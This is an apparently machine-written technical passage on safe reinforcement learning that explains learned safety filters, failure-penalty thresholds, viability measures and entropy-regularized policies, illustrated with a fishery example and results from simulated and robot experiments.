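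A safety filter enforces this. In each state, the filter separates permitted actions from forbidden ones with a straight boundary, and replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. For a cart that can push with a force from −1 to 1, the filter might permit only forces above −0.4. Engineers usually have to derive such boundaries from a model, but this filter learns them in simulation. It earns 1 point for each step inside the region that is safe and well understood, and receives a large penalty for leaving it. A further penalty discourages it from forbidding more actions than necessary.

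The agent then learns its task in the real environment with the filter on. The new data improve the model, the well-understood region grows, and the next filter can permit more. Eisele and colleagues repeated this cycle on two simulated tasks, with ten runs each. In CartPole, a cart must move to a goal near its physical limits without dropping the pole it balances. In Walker, a two-legged robot with 17 state variables must walk without falling.

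They compared Dyna-SAuR on CartPole and Walker with PPO-Lagrangian, with DH-RL, which learns a filter by interacting with a simulator, and with Infoprop-Dyna, which learns a similar model but ignores safety. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than any of the others on both tasks, and at most one per run on CartPole. It performed best of the three safety methods on CartPole and about as well as PPO-Lagrangian on Walker. Infoprop-Dyna performed better than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks.

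Dyna-SAuR's performance on Walker stopped improving early. Eisele and colleagues suggest that the method does not expand the well-understood region efficiently when there are many state variables. The failure counts begin only after the initial data collection, so they exclude any failures during it. The filter protects the agent only if the models are accurate wherever they agree, and models trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction.

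### What a test can confirm

The theorems above concern exact calculations or networks with bounded errors. For Monotone Viability Learning, the bound must hold in every state that the program has not yet removed. A test on random states can't establish this, because even if 60,000 of them contain no errors, one can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than 1 in 20,000 states have errors.

A policy also visits some states more often than others. If a network wrongly permits a high-reward shortcut, a reward-seeking agent will use it often. The agent's failure rate can then be much higher than one would expect from the share of misclassified states.

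All the results so far come from simulations. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, also used a real robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid. They trained a network to predict whether the robot's existing policy would lead to a fall or a collision. This is a narrower question than viability, since a different policy might still save the robot.

Their method addresses a weakness of the discounted safety equation, which passes information about a failure back by only one step per update. λ-Reachability instead looks at the lowest safety margin over a random number of recorded steps, up to 200. The table gives the share of states that the network called safe although a failure followed:

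| Test | λ-Reachability, simulated | λ-Reachability, real robot | Discounted equation, simulated | Discounted equation, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping balance on flat ground | 0.2% | 20% | 49% | 45% |
| Avoiding thrown balls | 6% | 31% | 60% | 72% |

In the simulation, a version of λ-Reachability that looked only one step ahead missed 47 percent of the doomed states on flat ground. Slow learning therefore seems to explain most of the discounted equation's errors here.

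Chen and colleagues trained all the networks in simulation and then applied them to data from the real robot, where λ-Reachability missed far more failures than it had in simulation. They suspect noisy sensors, because on flat ground a version that looked only two steps ahead on average did slightly better, missing 19 percent of failures. A network trained directly on complete simulated runs missed 20 percent on flat ground and 23 percent with thrown balls, so better training in simulation would not have removed most of the gap. The robot did not act on the warnings, so the experiment measured how well the networks predict failures, but not whether they can prevent them.

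## Failure penalties and the number of viable actions

Many engineers who have a reward for the task subtract a fixed penalty whenever the agent fails, rather than trying to find the viable set. They hope the penalty is large enough, because if it is too small, the agent will fail whenever failing gives a higher total reward. A very large penalty, however, might change how the agent does its task. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that in many problems a finite penalty prevents failure without affecting the task, and that any larger penalty does the same.

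### Why a finite penalty is enough

Massiani and colleagues compared two problems. In the penalized problem, the agent may fail, but it loses pγᵗ points if it fails at step t, where p is the penalty and γ the discount factor. In the constrained problem, the agent maximizes the task reward using only policies that never fail. They proved that if the agent starts in the viability kernel and p is above some finite value, every optimal policy for the penalized problem is also optimal for the constrained one.

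An agent that stays in the kernel never pays the penalty, so raising p does not change its policy's value. An agent that leaves the kernel will fail within some number of steps T and lose at least pγᵀ. A large enough p therefore makes leaving worse than staying from every viable state, so an optimal policy never leaves. Raising p further does not change which policies are optimal from those states.

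The proof assumes that transitions are deterministic, that rewards are bounded, that failure ends the process, and that there is an upper limit T on how long a doomed system can last. The continuous fishery violates the last assumption, because a stock just below 0.2 can take arbitrarily long to reach the floor. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that many smooth models lack such a limit, but argue that real systems usually fail sooner than these models predict.

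In the yearly fishery, suppose all years are ordinary, the reward is the catch, and the fishers discount the future by half each year (γ = 0.5). They pay the penalty in the year that begins with an empty sea. From a stock of 3, their plans have these values:

| Plan | No penalty | p = 1 | p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 1 unit every year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Take 3 units now | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Take 2 units now and 1 next year | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1.75 |

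Without a penalty, the fishers empty the sea at once. The threshold penalty is exactly 2 for stocks of both 4 and 5. More patient fishers, with γ above 2/3, need no penalty because the steady catch is worth more to them than emptying the sea.

Massiani and colleagues also give a formula for a penalty that is always sufficient:

p* = [ R (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min ] / γᵀ.

R is the highest reward in any state outside the kernel, and V_min is the lowest value of the best safe policy in any viable state. R_out is the highest reward for an action that is not viability-preserving, and R_in is the lowest reward for one that is. In the fishery, R = 2, R_out = 5, R_in = 1, V_min = 2 and T = 2 years, so p* = 38. This is 19 times the true threshold, because the formula combines the worst case for each term even when those cases can't occur together.

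### Discounting and slow failures

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived a simpler threshold. If the agent pays C at every step after failing, it is enough that

C > (r_max − r_min)/γⁿ − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step and n is the longest possible delay between a fatal action and the failure. A single payment of C/(1 − γ) at the moment of failure has the same effect. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this single payment must exceed:

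| Delay before failure | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 steps | 19 | 11 | 10 |
| 50 steps | 1,930 | 65 | 51 |
| 100 steps | 376,000 | 173 | 105 |

When γ is close to 1, the threshold is close to the number of steps, which is the most reward a doomed agent can collect before it fails. When γ is low, the agent heavily discounts a distant penalty, so the penalty has to be very large. Applying it earlier, when the agent enters a doomed state, would reduce the required size, but that requires knowing which states are doomed.

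A far-sighted agent can also need a large penalty if it loses points while operating. Failing can let it avoid future losses, which carry more weight as γ approaches 1. If rewards lie between −1 and 0 and the delay is 10 steps, the threshold is 29 for γ = 0.9, 111 for γ = 0.99, and 1,010 for γ = 0.999.

The threshold therefore depends on how the designer writes the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. When the only reward was 1 point for being at rest at the target height, any positive penalty was enough. When the satellite earned a point whenever it was near that height, whatever its speed, the threshold was 111, because it could collect points on its way to a crash. When it instead lost points for high speed and for using its thruster, the threshold was 136.

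If there is no task reward, any positive penalty works, much as rewards of 0 and 1 are enough to decide whether avoidance is possible. Every viable state then has value 0 and every doomed state has a negative value, so the viability kernel is the set of states with value 0. But in the satellite example, the threshold separating the two groups had to be between −0.0054 and 0, and a neural network could easily miss such a small difference.

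*CSPO* (2026) warns that very large penalties can also make training updates more erratic and the agent too cautious. It adds that a finite coefficient is enough for exact compliance only with certain kinds of penalty. If the penalty grows with the square of the violation, for example, a tiny violation is barely penalized, and exact compliance typically requires an infinite coefficient. Massiani and colleagues avoid this problem because their theory applies the full penalty to even the slightest failure.

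### When some risk is unavoidable

The theorem does not extend to limits on the probability of failure. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which an agent may take a lucrative but fatal action with a probability of at most 10 percent. The agent does best to always take the action if the penalty is below 10, and to never take it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, the agent is indifferent between all probabilities, so no penalty reliably makes it choose a probability of 10 percent.

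Massiani and colleagues expect their result to hold for random transitions if the worst-case kernel is not empty. If it is empty, as in the fishery with bad years, they suggest limiting the risk instead.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, took another approach to random transitions. They looked for a penalty that makes the agent minimize its probability of failure, and arrived at

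(R_max − R_min) · D / C.

D is the largest expected number of steps before the process ends. For any two policies, there is a state in which their chances of avoiding failure differ most, and C is the smallest such difference across all pairs of policies. The numerator is roughly the most task reward that a riskier policy can gain. Since that policy also raises the chance of failure by at least C in some state, a penalty above the ratio outweighs that gain. If rewards range from 0 to 1, D is 100 steps, and C is 1 percentage point, the ratio is 10,000.

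Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that no smaller penalty is ever enough. Their own example contradicts this, because a penalty that left out D still produced safe policies.

### Counting viable actions

A penalty can keep an agent in the viability kernel, but it does not measure how close the agent is to leaving. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) proposes grading each state by the number of its viability-preserving actions or, when actions are continuous, by the length or volume of the set of such actions. In the fishery, counting the entries in the table of viability-preserving harvests gives a measure of 0 for stocks of 1 and 2, 1 for a stock of 3, 2 for a stock of 4, and 3 for a stock of 5.

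With a stock of 3, the fishers have to take exactly 1 unit. With a stock of 5, they can make a mistake of 2 units and still fish forever.

Heim and colleagues state that an agent can keep its measure above a chosen level forever by taking only actions that lead to states above that level. This works in the fishery, where the fishers can stay at a stock of 5, but not in general, because a state can have three viable actions that all lead to a state with only one. A guarantee would require running the set recursion again, treating every state below the chosen level as a failure.

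An agent can learn the measure without a model. It starts by assuming that every action is viable. If an action leads to failure, the agent gives it the value 0. Otherwise, it gives the action the current measure of the next state. A state's measure is the number of its actions with a value above 0. In the fishery, taking 1 unit from a stock of 1 empties the sea, so stock 1 gets a measure of 0. The harvests that lead to stock 1 then get the value 0 too, and the measures are then correct. Heim and colleagues proved that in a finite system this procedure eventually finds every action that is not viable, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

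That would mean a great many failures, so for their experiments they used a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that predicts untested values from nearby tested ones and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The program kept two estimates of which actions are viable. It used the optimistic one to calculate the measure, so that it would not rule out viable actions too soon, and the cautious one to choose what to try. Among the actions the cautious estimate allowed, it tried the one whose value was most uncertain.

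They tested this on two simulated systems, each with one state variable and one action variable:

| System | Steps | Failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceship hovering above the ground | 250 | 8% | close to the true measure, despite a poor initial guess |
| Runner with a springy leg, choosing its landing angle | 500 | 8% | somewhat cautious, but nearly the whole viable set |

These percentages mean about 20 crashes and 40 falls. Because the measure usually shrinks gradually towards the edge of the viable set, the program could locate most of the edge without crossing it. Where the measure dropped abruptly, the program had to fail many more times to find the edge. Heim and colleagues recommend the method only for systems in which failures are costly but not critical, and they call scaling it to more variables a key challenge.

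### Rewarding randomness

Counting requires knowing which actions are viable. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, found that a common training method favours states with many viable actions without anyone having to count them. In *entropy-regularized* reinforcement learning, the agent earns extra points for choosing its actions at random. Its bonus in each state is αH, where α is the "temperature" and

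H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

is the entropy of its choice, with π(a) the probability of action a. The entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action, and ln k, its maximum, if it chooses among k actions with equal probability. Engineers usually add this bonus to encourage exploration.

If the agent must never fail, it can choose only viable actions, so its entropy in a state with k viable actions is at most ln k. In the fishery, this limit is 0 for a stock of 3, 0.69 for 4, and 1.10 for 5. An agent that wants a high total bonus has a reason to avoid states where the limit is low.

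For example, suppose the fishers may take only viability-preserving harvests, care only about the bonus, and have a discount factor of 0.9. At a stock of 5, the best policy is to take 1 unit 73 percent of the time, 2 units 22 percent of the time, and 3 units 4 percent of the time. At a stock of 4, it is to take 1 unit 84 percent of the time and 2 units 16 percent of the time. The fishers thus favour a large stock, although they get no reward for fish. But if they keep choosing at random, they will eventually reach a stock of 3, where they have no choice left. If they always take the most likely harvest instead, the stock stays at 5 forever.

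After training, engineers often use this policy of always taking the most likely action, called the *mode*. Massiani and colleagues illustrate its behaviour on a small board with a cliff in the middle of the bottom row. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, has to reach the right-hand column, and loses a point per move. A fence stops it from stepping off the cliff, so it has three moves next to the cliff and four elsewhere. Its entropy is therefore at most 1.10 next to the cliff and 1.39 elsewhere.

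At a low temperature, the agent's most likely path runs close to the cliff. As the temperature rises, the path moves further away and takes longer. If the agent maximizes only entropy, its most likely path from the left side of the board ends in the top left corner, far from both the cliff and the goal.

Massiani and colleagues add up the entropy of the agent's own action choices instead of the 2019 counts of viable actions, because a count includes actions that would be unwise to take. A state can have a high score under the counts even if most of its viable actions lead to states with few viable actions, as long as one of them leads somewhere better. With entropy, an action adds to the score only to the extent that the agent is likely to take it.

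### Penalties with a random policy

Without the fence, the designer needs a penalty again, but no finite penalty makes the agent completely safe. The optimal policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(q/α), which is never zero. Here q is the value of the action, including future bonuses, and α is the temperature. With two actions whose values differ by 10 points, the agent takes the worse one 0.005 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, and 12 percent of the time at a temperature of 5.

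Massiani and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty brings the probability of each fatal action below any chosen level, and the other probabilities arbitrarily close to those of the constrained problem. The remaining risk still adds up over many steps.

The mode avoids this problem. Above a finite penalty, the most likely action in every viable state is viable and, ties aside, matches the most likely action in the constrained problem. The penalty used in the proof is a constant plus a term proportional to the temperature. Raising the temperature to make the agent more cautious, without also raising the penalty, may therefore make it less safe.

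### Tests with disturbances

Massiani and colleagues then tested whether a higher temperature helps an agent withstand disturbances. They trained agents without disturbances, using 25 random seeds for each temperature, and tested the mode of each policy in 100 runs with a random number added to every action. In the first task, the agent balances a pendulum and fails if it tilts by 90 degrees or more. The reward draws the agent towards a tilt of 40 degrees, which its motor is too weak to hold. In the second task, a one-legged robot hops forward without falling. The table gives the share of runs without a failure, for disturbances up to the size shown:

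| Temperature | Pendulum, 1.0 | Pendulum, 1.6 | Pendulum, 2.0 | Hopper, none | Hopper, 0.5 | Hopper, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 98% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

The largest of these disturbances match the strongest command the motors accept. The pendulum's motor accepts commands between −2 and 2, and the hopper's motors accept commands between −1 and 1.

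Raising the temperature helped a great deal overall, but not every increase helped, and a temperature of 1.0 was often worse than 0.8. On the hopper, the results also varied widely between seeds. At higher temperatures, the agents earned less task reward because they kept the pendulum more upright and hopped more slowly. Some hoppers learned to stand still, which is safe but doesn't accomplish the task. It is unclear whether the penalty for falling was 500, as in the description of the experiment, or 300, as in the list of settings.

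The experiments are the only evidence that entropy protects against disturbances. Massiani and colleagues proved that raising the temperature never lowers the constrained policy's total discounted entropy, which they use as a measure of robustness, but they did not prove that the mode of a higher-entropy policy fails less often under disturbances. Their proofs about penalties also assume finitely many states and actions, deterministic transitions and exact values, whereas both test tasks have continuous states and the agents used neural networks.

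### Objections to penalties and counts

Choosing a penalty requires knowing the scale of the task reward. If the fishers count their catch in crates that each hold a tenth of a unit, the threshold rises from 2 to 20. A designer who knows the range of the rewards can easily correct for this. But if people disagree about whether a good catch is worth 1 point or 1,000, they will also disagree about the penalty. A shield that removes fatal actions does not depend on the reward scale.

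Some methods let the agent estimate the range. Thomas and colleagues recalculate the penalty from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues use the agent's value estimates. Either penalty can be too small until the agent has seen the largest reward that failure could bring. The designer must also know or guess the longest delay before failure, which depends on the transition function.

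Penalties of 100 and 1,000 points lead to the same optimal policies if both are above the threshold, so the penalty is not an estimate of how bad failure is. People who disagree about the harm can still agree on a penalty that is large enough for all of them. As with the table of viability-preserving harvests, this works only if they all consider failure unacceptable whatever the gain.

A different problem with the count of viable actions is that it depends on how the designer lists them. If the fishers can take their unit of fish with either a red boat or a blue one, a stock of 3 has two viable actions instead of one, although it is no safer. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed the same problem with rewarding the entropy of actions and proposed rewarding the entropy of the next state instead. The choice of boat then adds no reward,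 because both boats leave the same stock. But the result still depends on how finely the designer divides the states.

A count also ignores how likely mistakes are. A state with 10 viable actions out of 1,000 scores higher than one with 2 out of 2, but an agent that acts at random is safe only in the second. Using the share of viable actions instead would correct this only if a mistake were equally likely to result in any action. This isn't the case, for example, when fishers who aim for 1 unit are more likely to take 2 by accident than 5.

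The measure gives a score of 0 to every action that is not viable, however serious the failure. A robot that will stumble onto a mat and one that will fall down a stairwell both have no viable actions, so all their actions score 0.
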